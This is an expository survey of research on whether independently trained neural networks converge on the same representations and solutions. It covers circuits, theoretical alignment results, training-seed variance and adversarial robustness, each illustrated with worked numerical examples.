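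Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Mamba and Transformers on *induction*, the ability to continue a pattern that has already appeared. After reading "Ada Lovelace" once, a model with an induction circuit will predict "Lovelace" the next time it reads "Ada". In a Transformer, one attention head typically records at each position which token came just before. A later head finds the position whose record matches the current token and copies the token there. Wang, Ge and colleagues found an analogous circuit in Mamba, except that Mamba writes information about a token into its state one position late, a step they found no sign of in Transformers. They also used sparse autoencoders to match most of the two models' features. Oruganti (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, likewise reports strong agreement between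 features, and suggests that some features in state-space models reset the running state, which a Transformer wouldn't need to do.

Fu and colleagues made a similar comparison on released models, measuring representations rather than circuits. The table pairs Transformers with state-space models of similar size. The last column shows a harder test, on numbers of up to six digits that span several tokens. For this test, they probed a middle layer at the number's last token, so the model had to have carried information forward from the earlier tokens.

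| Model | Type | κ, by 10 | κ, by 3 | κ, by 7 | κ, by 1,000 (long numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Transformer | 99.9% | 73.7% | −10.1% | 92.1% |
| Mamba-2.8B | State-space | 99.9% | 99.4% | 5.7% | 98.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Transformer | 100% | 99.8% | −10.2% | 92.1% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | State-space | 100% | 48.5% | −8.1% | 92.7% |

Transformers and state-space models agree almost perfectly on remainders by 10. Both carry the information across tokens, Transformers through attention and state-space models through their state. Remainders by 7 aren't readable in either, though the far larger DeepSeek-V3, a Transformer, reaches 84%. The models differ on remainders by 3, but architecture doesn't explain the difference, because the state-space model does better in the smaller pair and the Transformer does better in the larger one.

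## What drives solutions together or apart

Networks that use the same broad method to add numbers on a clock face still differ in the details, so an explanation of convergence has to account for these differences as well as the similarities. The best-known candidate is the *contravariance principle* from *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021). According to this principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions are likely to be more alike.

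Fitting a curve to points works the same way. A cubic has four coefficients, so infinitely many cubics pass through two given points, but only one passes through four. However, the argument assumes that the model's size is fixed. A polynomial with ten coefficients still has six free after four points.

Thompson's circuit only had to tell two tones apart, which many strange mechanisms can do. A network that has to recognise a thousand kinds of object, from any angle and in any light, has far fewer options, because each further demand rules out some mechanisms. The principle therefore predicts more convergence on messy real-world tasks than on toy ones. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) conclude in *Contravariance Theory* that neuroscientists should train their models on complicated natural tasks, because simplified ones allow solutions too simple to resemble a brain's.

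Whether networks find the same solution depends on how tightly the task constrains the mechanism, and difficulty in the everyday sense is only a rough guide to that. Memorising a phone book of random numbers, for example, is hard but barely restricts how a network stores the entries.

### Scarce solutions or a preference for simple ones

Huh and colleagues proposed three causes for the convergence they measured, and the first is contravariance applied to many tasks at once. Fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for only a few of them. They also count every training example as a constraint, and note that predicting the next word of ordinary text amounts to many tasks. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) emphasizes variety, arguing that the tasks must together cover all the ways in which the underlying data vary. By that standard, there is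 little reason to expect a system that only predicts protein structures to converge with one that only keeps a car in its lane, and Huh and colleagues allow for this exception.

Their second cause is capacity. Two small networks may both be unable to represent the best solution and end up with different poor ones, while two large networks can both reach it. But a large network can also represent many more solutions, like the polynomial with ten coefficients. Huh and colleagues propose a third cause, *simplicity bias*, to explain why a network with a billion weights would not learn a needlessly complicated representation of its own. Deep networks tend to fit their data in simple ways even when training does not penalise complexity, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency grows with size. A rule such as "take the smoothest curve" would similarly pick one of the many candidate polynomials.

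Separately trained networks could find similar solutions because few exist, or because many exist and training favours the simple ones. In the second case, a search that favours something else should find different solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) runs such a search by training recurrent networks one after another on the same task and penalising each for activity that a linear map could predict from the earlier networks. The later networks still solved the tasks, which were classics from neuroscience, but in different ways. An ordinary network typically stores a value by letting its activity settle at a fixed point, whereas the alternatives stored it in activity that kept changing. Some of the alternatives did better than ordinary networks under difficult new conditions.

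On those tasks, then, networks converge more because training favors certain solutions than because few solutions exist. This doesn't refute the contravariance principle, which allows many solutions for simple tasks like these.

### A handful of ways to keep time

Ordinary training can also produce variety without such a penalty. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Turner, Dabholkar and Barak first trained 10,000 copies of a network with two neurons and four weights, each from random starting weights. The network starts in the state (1, 0) and has to be in the state (0, 1) at time 10. Some networks settled near the target, others circled close to it indefinitely, and others passed through it at the right moment and then faded to zero. All of these solutions score well because the loss depends only on the state at time 10.

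In a larger task, the network receives two pulses and must produce a third after the same interval. Turner and colleagues trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 units and reduced each one's behaviour to a small graph of states and transitions. Four graphs covered 93% of the networks. Some networks ran through the same sequence of internal states in both intervals, while others timed each interval separately. When the second pulse came unusually late, one network that reused its sequence produced the third pulse before the second arrived.

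Architecture affected which solutions were likely. One type of solution never occurred among the 400 plain networks but was the most common type among GRUs, a recurrent design with gates that control what it retains. Other types occurred in every architecture tested. The outcome was therefore contingent, but limited to a few types of solution. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) likewise reports that training on one task with one loss produced several internal structures, though most runs shared one feature.

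Turner and colleagues saw that a more complex task could make solutions less varied, because it imposes more constraints, or more varied, because it may allow more algorithms. A further task, in which the context determines which input to add up over time, produced much less varied solutions. They conjecture that this is because the task requires an informative output throughout the trial instead of one answer at the end. If they are right, the number of points in a trial at which the loss depends on the output matters more than how complicated the task looks.

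### Harder tasks and wider networks

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) varied task difficulty. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks: remembering the last signal on each of several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing a sine wave of a given frequency, and tracking a position from speed and direction. For each condition, they trained 50 networks from different starting weights, stopped them at the same error threshold, and measured how much the 50 networks differed at three levels.

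- *Dynamics.* From each network's activity over time, they fitted a linear rule A that predicts the next state. The distance between networks X and Y is the smallest value of ‖A_X − C A_Y C⁻¹‖ over all rotations and reflections C. Two networks whose activity circles at 10° per step are at distance zero even if different neurons take part, but a network that circles at 20° is some way from both.
- *Weights.* They compared the networks' recurrent weights after reordering the units to make the two tables as similar as possible.
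- *Behaviour.* They doubled the delay or the length of the trial and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors.

They made the tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay or requiring a second output. They used a separate setting to control *feature learning*, which is how much training changes a network's initially random internal features. Their regularisation penalised either the number of independent patterns in the recurrent weights or the total size of the weights. The penalty on total size drives many weights to zero.

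| Change | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Stronger feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Wider network | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Regularisation | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The first row supports the contravariance principle for dynamics, but not for weights. Huang and Rajan (2026) attribute the difference to how far training has to move the weights. A network can solve an easy task using its random starting features, but it has to build new features for a harder one. Its weights therefore move farther from their starting point, and networks that start from different points end up more widely scattered. The weights did move farther on the harder tasks.

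Yamins and Nayebi cite this result as one their theory predicts, since many weight settings can carry out the same computation through reordering, rescaling, and redundant or unused units. But the weight distance already allows for reordering, and these networks use tanh units, which can't be freely rescaled because their response is S-shaped. Redundant and unused units could still contribute to the scatter, as could changes of sign, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Huang and colleagues also define the distance in absolute terms, so it grows as the weights grow, and some of the scatter may reflect the size of the weights.

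The weight distances in the third row need a similar caution. Huang and colleagues divide the distance by the number of weights to compare networks of different widths. In the width experiment, a network with N units starts with recurrent weights of typical size √N, so the distance between two unrelated networks grows like N^1.5, while the number of weights grows like N². The quotient would therefore halve between 64 and 256 units even if the networks had nothing in common. The results for dynamics and behaviour don't have this problem. They support the capacity hypothesis, but Huang and colleagues held the strength of feature learning fixed. Without that control, widening a network tends to make it rely more on its random starting features, which can make the dynamics less alike.

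The second row shows that networks can have more similar dynamics on familiar trials yet differ more on longer ones. Huang and colleagues suspect that strong feature learning makes networks fit the training trials too closely. They also found that the four factors affected the geometry of representations differently from the dynamics, so a result at one level of description can't be assumed to hold at another.

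### Why a bend survives an affine map

Yamins and Nayebi give such an argument for geometry and single units. Let z be the list of weighted sums that a layer computes before its ReLU. Networks A and B are *weakly aligned* at a layer if one affine map, a matrix plus a constant shift, turns A's list into B's for every input without losing information:

z_B = T z_A + a.

They are *strongly aligned* if each unit in A has its own partner in B whose value is a fixed multiple of its own. Yamins and Nayebi prove that weak alignment at two successive layers implies strong alignment at the first, for every unit the task uses, even though weak alignment alone allows any rotation of a layer.

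The proof relies on the bend in the ReLU. Let A have a unit with z = x − 1 and B a unit with z = x − 2. Before the ReLU the two are weakly aligned, since one is the other minus 1. Afterwards they are not:

| Input x | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: max(0, x − 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| B: max(0, x − 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No affine map can turn A into B, because it would have to send 0, 0.5 and 1 to 0 but 2 to 1. A's graph bends at x = 1 and B's at x = 2. Multiplying a function by a nonzero constant and adding another constant changes its height and steepness but doesn't move the bend. So if the next layers of A and B are weakly aligned too, their bends must be in the same places. Each unit in A must then have a counterpart in B that crosses zero at exactly the same inputs, and under an affine map that makes one a multiple of the other. In a layer with many units the bends are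 creases, and rotating the layer would turn them so that they no longer line up with their counterparts.

A unit is *used* if the task's inputs fall on both sides of its bend and the next layer gives its output some weight. Yamins and Nayebi then measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of used units in the layer with which any network of the given architecture can keep its loss below a chosen level. If A performs that well and its layer has d units, then

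AxisAlign ≥ m/d,

where AxisAlign is the share of A's units with an exact partner in B. Take a layer of 3,072 units, a common size in Vision Transformers. If the task forces the network to use 2,304 of them, at least 75% must match. If it forces only 150, the guarantee drops to about 5%.

Real networks are never exactly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version. It subtracts a penalty that depends on the mismatch at both layers and on a constant they have not calculated.

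According to a second theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned at the last layer and no layer contains redundant units, the layer before must be strongly aligned, then the layer before that, and so on towards the input. Yamins and Nayebi call this *zippering*. It happens because two different sets of nonlinear functions add up to the same total only in a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights.

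The name comes from a pattern that Thobani and colleagues found in 2025 in AlexNet-like networks trained from different seeds. A linear map matched two such networks closely before each nonlinearity, less closely after it, and closely again at the next layer, so a plot of the scores looks like the teeth of a zip.

The approximate form of this theorem shows how quickly the guarantee can weaken. Let e be the mismatch at the last layer, and let each step back magnify a mismatch by at most L. At a layer of d units that lies k steps back, the share of units that match to accuracy θ is at least

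1 − e²L²ᵏ / ((1 − θ)²d).

With made-up but harmless-looking values (e = 0.1, L = 2, θ = 0.9 and d = 768), the guarantee falls from 99.5% one layer back to 67% four layers back, and disappears five layers back.

### Do large networks meet the conditions?

Both guarantees depend on networks having few spare units. Large networks are known for having far more weights than their tasks seem to need, and Braun and colleagues' duplicated units show that a layer can easily contain redundant units without changing its output. Yamins and Nayebi reply that m should be compared with the width of a layer, not with the total number of weights. Language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that they use the extra width. Yamins and Nayebi expect m/d to be moderate or high in many trained networks, and propose measuring it by pruning units or retraining narrower networks.

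Some evidence of this kind already exists, and it isn't encouraging. If, as Nandan and colleagues reported, GPT-2 small has only a slightly higher loss without about 94% of its neurons, m can be only about 6% of the width on average. Gurnee and colleagues failed to match most neurons between seeds, even though Yamins and Nayebi expect single units to match in that part of a Transformer, unlike in the residual stream. In Dravid and colleagues' comparisons, the share of matching neurons fell as networks grew.

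None of this contradicts the theorems, because the networks may not meet the theorems' conditions. They may have many dispensable units, or they may use nearly all their units but not be close enough to weak alignment. Either way, the theorems so far guarantee little about single neurons in language models.

Training could also lead to the exceptions to zippering. These have probability zero if weights are spread evenly over all possible values, but gradient descent doesn't choose weights that way. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason why it would favour the exceptions, but they leave the question open.

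The theorems also assume that the networks share much of their architecture. They define m for one fixed design and compare networks layer by layer. Yamins and Nayebi extend the results to networks of different depths, but only where the corresponding steps can be matched. An image network and a language model solve different tasks, so contravariance in this form doesn't explain any agreement between them. Yamins and Nayebi regard the Platonic hypothesis as a related but separate claim, supported mainly by measurements.

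### Equal outputs and nearly equal outputs

Zippering needs aligned outputs to start from, and good scores alone don't provide them. The relevant theory concerns *identifiability*, the conditions under which a model's outputs determine its internals. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved a result of this kind in 2021 for a broad family that includes ordinary language models. Such a model turns an input x into a final list f(x) of d numbers, holds a vector g(y) for each possible answer y, and gives that answer a probability proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). Comparing each answer with a reference answer y₀ gives

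log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = (g(y) − g(y₀)) · f(x).

If a second model gives exactly the same probabilities, with its own f′ and g′, the right-hand sides must be equal too. Choose d answers whose difference vectors point in independent directions in both models, and stack those vectors in tables G and G′. Then

G f(x) = G′ f′(x), so f(x) = G⁻¹G′ f′(x).

The same matrix G⁻¹G′ works for every input, so equal outputs force the final representations to agree up to a linear map.

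The proof needs exact equality. Suppose two networks sort photographs into four classes, and each gives every class a direction in a plane:

| Class | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | East | East |
| Dog | North | West |
| Car | West | North |
| Bus | South | South |

Let f(x) have length 10 and point in the direction of the right class, and let each g(y) have length 1. For a photograph of a cat, "cat" scores 10, the classes at right angles to it score 0, and the opposite class scores −10. Both networks therefore give "cat" a probability of about 99.99% and differ only in how they divide the rest. Network A gives "dog" a probability of about 1 in 22,000 and "car" 1 in 485 million, and network B swaps these probabilities.

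No linear or affine map connects the two layouts. In A, the midpoint between cat and car is also the midpoint between dog and bus. An affine map would preserve that coincidence, but in B the first midpoint lies to the north-east and the second to the south-west. Making f(x) longer can bring the outputs arbitrarily close together without changing either layout.

Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that two models' outputs can be arbitrarily close, by the usual measure of the gap between probability distributions, while their representations are far from linearly related. They also defined a stricter measure under which close outputs guarantee similar representations. In their experiments on artificial data, wider networks had closer outputs by that measure and more similar representations. So near-perfect performance doesn't rule out different representations, although training may tend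 to avoid the worst cases.

### Variables that two models must share

John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that a wide variety of learners will settle on the same compact summaries of the world, because those summaries keep only the information that matters elsewhere. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but its effect on the rest of a machine depends mostly on one number, its angle of rotation. A weaker version allows for a small set of useful summaries from which learners may choose differently.

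Wentworth and David Lorell later gave conditions under which the correspondence is guaranteed. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about some observable things but explain them with different internal variables. A *natural latent* is a variable that meets two conditions:

1. *Mediation.* Once one knows the variable, the separate observations carry no further information about each other.
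2. *Redundancy.* One can work out the variable from any one of the observations alone.

If two photographs show opposite sides of a turning gear, the gear's angle explains everything they have in common, as long as their other details, such as scratches, are independent. The angle can also be determined from either photograph alone, so it is a natural latent.

Let M be any variable in the second agent's model that satisfies mediation. Given M, the two photographs are independent. But one can read the angle from either photograph, and the two readings always agree. Readings that are independent given M can always agree only if M fixes the angle, so M must contain the angle, whatever else it contains and however the agent encodes the angle.

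Many useful variables fail the second condition. The bias of a coin explains any resemblance between two tosses, but a single toss isn't enough to determine the bias. If each observation is a batch of 1,000 tosses, either batch is enough to estimate the bias to within about 1.6 percentage points, so the condition nearly holds. Wentworth and Lorell also cover such cases, with a correspondingly approximate guarantee.

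The guarantee concerns the information in a probabilistic model, so it doesn't imply that two networks will have a matching neuron, direction or circuit. A network could contain the angle in a very tangled form. The guarantee also requires the two agents to agree in their predictions and divide the world into the same observations. Wentworth accepts that abstractions depend on experience. People who have never seen snow probably have no concept of it, though he expects them to recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they see it.

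### The same data or the same world

If concepts depend on experience, today's networks may agree largely because they train on the same material. Huh and colleagues' own mathematical argument leaves room for this. They consider an idealised network that learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together, and show that the similarity of two items a and b in such a network approaches

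log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

up to a constant. P(a, b) is the probability of finding a and b together. If 1% of passages mention snow, 0.1% mention sledges and 0.05% mention both, the pair occurs 50 times as often as chance would produce, and the similarity is log 50, or about 3.9. That number describes a collection of text. Two networks trained on the same collection should converge on it even if the collection gives a distorted picture of winter.

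Agreement between networks with different training sets is more informative. Lenc and Vedaldi could join early layers of networks trained on different photograph collections, and maps of colours derived from photographs and from text have roughly the same shape. Huh and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which Moschella and colleagues connected a text encoder trained in one language, such as English, to a decoder trained in another, such as French, without training a layer to join them. Shared training examples therefore can't be the whole explanation, but these cases are weaker evidence against the influence of similar choices about what to record, since people photograph similar things everywhere, and English and French texts cover many of the same events.

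The blog essay *When neural network representations converge* (van Bree, 2024) discusses a study by Chen and Bonner that compared vision networks with human brains. They broke down the activity of many networks into separate dimensions and measured how well other networks, and human brain scans, could predict each one. The brain scans tended to best predict the dimensions that many networks shared, although most dimensions scored low on both measures. Van Bree points out that brains don't train on ImageNet, so that dataset's statistics can't easily explain the overlap. He suggests that networks and brains may be meeting the same constraints on solving the task efficiently. However, the dimensions that untrained networks shared also tended to match the brain, though less well, so some of the overlap comes from architecture and the test images.

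Bangachev and colleagues stress that a representation depends on both the trained network and its inputs, so the measured similarity of two networks depends partly on the test images. The same two networks could look alike on ordinary photographs and quite different on X-rays, just as vec2vec translated less accurately on medical records.

There is also direct evidence that training data matter. Huh and colleagues cite Conwell and colleagues' finding that training data strongly affect how well networks match brains. Fu and colleagues changed what a Transformer learned about numbers by altering its training texts. Huh and colleagues add that some of the convergence may come from researchers' own choices, because they tend to want systems that reason like people and favour designs that run well on the available chips.

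A cleaner test would keep the architecture and training method fixed and change only the data. Splitting one web crawl into two halves would show how much depends on shared documents, but both halves would have the same biases. Collections that different people gathered by different methods would be better, especially if the researchers first measured which statistics the collections share. If agreement between the networks depended on those shared statistics and not on the quirks of each collection, the structure of the world would be the better explanation. A network learns about the world only through its data, so in practice "the structure of the world" has to mean the regularities that recur in independently gathered data. Agreement between two of today's large language models is poor evidence for this explanation, because both have probably trained on much of the same web text.

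## Whether shared solutions are also robust

Separately trained networks may agree because they all learned a lasting regularity, or because they all learned the same shortcut. Agreement alone therefore doesn't show that a solution will hold up on unfamiliar inputs. Thompson's circuit faltered when the room warmed up, and the trained skull lost its shape when single weights changed, but neither experiment compared failures across runs. Studies of many networks at once have found all four combinations:

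| | Brittle | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent | Language networks with equal test scores but very different scores on reordered sentences | Image classifiers trained to resist small changes, compared by the labels they give |
| Convergent | Ordinary image classifiers that the same tiny changes can fool | Image classifiers trained to resist small changes, compared by their representations |

Both robust cases concern the same kind of network. On one large collection of photographs, the representations of these networks grow more alike, but the labels they assign do not.

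### Equal scores, unequal failures

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT, a language network, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top. On new sentence pairs like those used in training, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two networks gave the same answer on 93.1% of the pairs.

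They then tested the networks on HANS, whose sentence pairs expose specific shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. This fails when the subject and object swap places, since a doctor can visit a lawyer without the lawyer visiting the doctor. On such pairs the scores ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The networks performed fairly consistently in five of the test's six main categories. Nearly all the variation was in the sixth, which includes the swapped sentences.

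The training examples evidently did little to favor networks that track who did what over networks that match words, so chance determined which kind training produced. These seem to be distinct types of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found that the networks that did relatively well on these pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss landscape.

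In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different networks that do equally well on new data like the training data. They contrast this with failures that the data make unavoidable. For example, doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion they suspect is cancerous, so a network trained on such photographs gets its best score by relying partly on the ink. Networks trained from different seeds should then all fail in the same way on photographs without ink, whereas underspecification should make them fail in different ways.

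To test for this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from different seeds. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, all starting from the same weights, which came from training on 300 million other images. The table gives average accuracy and its standard deviation across seeds, both in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
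| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

For ResNet-50, scores varied across seeds about 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A seed's score on ordinary photographs was also a poor predictor of its score on the corrupted ones.

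Most of the brittleness, however, was common to all seeds. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points on average, and a seed one standard deviation better than average lost only 2.4 points less. On ObjectNet, two separately trained copies of ResNet-50 gave the same label to 49% of images on average. Both can have been right on at most 26%, so they made the same mistake on at least 23%. Underspecification explains why these networks differ, but not why they all do so badly. The BERT results on swapped sentences are different, because they range from complete failure to moderate success depending on the run.

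Seeds can also affect failures with serious consequences. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in diabetics, and the copies' accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on photographs from familiar cameras. In another experiment, 100 BERT networks had to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Their accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the correlation between their gender associations for professions and the share of women in those professions ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

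### Seeds in newer language models

A spread in test scores can exaggerate the difference between networks, because a finite test set adds random noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on the same task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points for the smaller network and 2.24 for the larger. The paper estimated that unlimited test examples would reduce these figures to 0.21 and 2.08. Subtracting the variances, which add when independent, gives about 0.8 points of test-set noise in both cases. That noise accounts for nearly all the variation in the smaller network but little in the larger one.

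More recent studies have repeated the pretraining itself. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled 50 runs of the Pythia language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. They found that some runs were outliers.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that such models give to the next token. If one model gives token w the probability p(w) and the other gives it q(w), the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

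D = Σ p(w) log [p(w)/q(w)].

Early in training, models trained from different seeds all predict every token about equally often. Their predictions then become alike, quickly drift apart, and slowly come back together. Larger models come back together sooner, and the smallest never do. Models also agree more on common words and on grammatical words such as "of". The results suggest that the seed matters less in larger models, at least on ordinary text, where one would expect the most agreement.

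*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (September 2026) tested whether language models benefit from a short warm-up on artificial data, using three seeds for a model with 3 billion weights. The warm-up's effect on each category of practical task had the same sign in all three seeds. Its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while models trained without the warm-up differed from each other by up to 1.6 points on that test. Three seeds are too few to detect a rare outlier.

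Seeds also matter when developers adapt a finished model to a task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that runs with different seeds vary significantly in overall scores and in answers to individual questions. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites evidence that small language models can diverge even when every seed is fixed, because of tiny differences in how the hardware performs calculations.

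So the spread persists in recent small and medium-sized models. Its size in the biggest commercial models is much harder to measure, because repeating their training costs so much. Even the 3-billion-weight experiments on artificial data used about 1.07 trillion tokens, which made it impractical to repeat most of the settings with extra seeds.

### Why one change fools many networks

An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately changed, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gives the wrong answer. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, note that a change computed for one image classifier often fools classifiers with other architectures too, though getting them to give a particular wrong label is harder. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) uses how well such changes transfer between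 69 classifiers to measure how similar the classifiers are. By that measure, changing the starting weights or training settings made less difference than changing the architecture.

One explanation is that the networks all rely on the same fragile evidence. Suppose each of 10,000 pixels has an average value of +0.02 in pictures of cats and −0.02 in pictures of dogs, plus independent random variation with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel is very weak evidence, but the sum of all 10,000 averages +200 for cats and −200 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign identifies the animal correctly about 97.7% of the time.

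Lowering every pixel of a cat picture by 0.04 changes each one by only 4% of its normal variation, but it lowers the sum by 400, which usually makes the picture count as a dog. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and shift the sum by about 4. The sum is the best evidence here, so every network that scores as well as possible has to rely on it, and the same change will fool all of them.

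Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that real photographs contain many patterns like this. Let y be +1 or −1 for the two classes, and let f(x) be a feature of image x, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is *useful* if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over images. It is *robustly useful* if it stays useful after the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

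E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

The pixel sum passes the first test but fails the second. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not it passes the second test. Their key experiment checks whether networks really use such fragile features:

1. Take an ordinary photograph, say of a dog, and pick a new class at random, say "cat".
2. Change the photograph very slightly, until a trained classifier labels it "cat".
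3. Record its label as "cat", and treat the rest of the training photographs in the same way.
4. Train a new network on this collection, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The labels in the new collection look wrong to a person, but the new network classified ordinary photographs well. It can't have learned to do this from the visible objects, because the labels had almost nothing to do with them. The tiny changes must have contained patterns that also help to tell real cats from real dogs.

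In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training photographs to keep mainly the features that an attack-resistant network uses. Networks trained in the ordinary way on the altered photographs were fairly resistant too, even when their architecture differed from that of the network used to alter the photographs. This is strong evidence that much of the weakness to attack comes from the data, which would explain why separately trained networks share it.

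Such features aren't the only source of adversarial examples, though. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed some that don't use them, so a new network trained on those examples learns nothing that carries over to ordinary photographs. People can also sometimes make sense of the changes. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed how a computer had labelled adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them.

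Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, blame superposition instead, since it makes the directions of different features overlap. Suppose 100 other features each overlap with the "cat" direction by 0.1. Activating each of them by a barely noticeable 0.1 adds

100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

to the apparent strength of "cat", as if a cat were fully present. Such coincidences are rare in ordinary images, but an attacker can arrange them deliberately.

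Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks represented more of them and generally became easier to attack. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced this superposition, the representation of more features than there are hidden units. The evidence from real classifiers is less direct because nobody can yet control how much superposition they have. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activity of attack-resistant ResNets more accurately than that of ordinary ones, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

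They also explain the mislabelled photographs, by proposing that each tiny change contains a mixture of features that are useful in themselves. Attacks that transfer between networks are harder to explain this way if the random seed determines which features overlap. But the training data may determine much of the overlap, because features that rarely occur together can overlap with little interference.

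### Networks trained to resist change

Developers can make a classifier more robust by *adversarial training*. At each step, they look for the small change that does the most damage and train the network to give the right label anyway:

minimise E[max_δ L(x + δ, y)],

where L is the loss on one image. This removes much of the benefit of fragile features. If ordinary networks can choose from a great many such features, each may use a somewhat different selection, and adversarial training should then make networks more alike.

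Haydn Jones and colleagues tested this in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022). They first had to deal with a problem that Olah and colleagues had raised, which is that detectors for different things, such as fur and dogs, can respond to many of the same photographs. In *a better index of similarity*, Jones gives the example of one network that detects cats' ears and another that detects cats' tails.

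The remedy is to make images that keep only the features one network uses. Researchers start with a photograph of another class, such as a toucan, and adjust its pixels until the first network's representation of it matches that network's representation of a cat. If the network detects only tails, the resulting *inverted image* should show a toucan with a cat's tail. The tail detector still responds to this image, but the ear detector doesn't. Across nine ordinary architectures, CKA averaged 0.67 on normal photographs and was much lower on inverted images.

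Jones and colleagues found that making networks with different architectures more robust also made them more alike on inverted images. They concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) also found that adversarial training made different architectures respond more alike. Ordinary networks must share some fragile features, because attacks transfer between them, but their low similarity scores on inverted images suggest that each architecture also relies on features of its own.

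Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, confirmed the main result on ImageNet with three further measures of similarity. On two smaller datasets, the result held for inverted images, but most measures showed no clear trend for ordinary photographs. They also found that more robust networks agreed less often on how to label ordinary photographs.

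Robust networks tend to be less accurate, which leaves more room for disagreement. But Klabunde and colleagues removed the last layer of the most robust ImageNet networks and trained a new one on the same representations. The resulting networks were less accurate and somewhat less robust, but they agreed with each other more often than the originals or ordinary networks did. So the representations had enough in common to support similar labels, and the original last layers had used that common structure differently. Networks that resist small changes to an image can evidently still differ in how they label ordinary photographs.

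### Failures that people can recognise

Convergence between networks and people would be more reassuring than convergence among networks alone, because a network could then fail only where a person might. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan aimed at something like this in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). Their classifier receives several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. A successful attack has to work at many scales at once, which rules out many patterns of fine-grained noise.

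The blog essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes the attacks that still worked. One turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the white parts as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and giving it spikes. The essay argues that networks trained on internet pictures converge on human-like concepts of mountains and elephants, provided their architecture forces them to be consistent across scales.

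However, recognisable failures don't prove that a classifier is robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that attacks adapted to this defense defeated it in most cases. The elephant with spikes may therefore reflect only what the earlier attacks happened to find.

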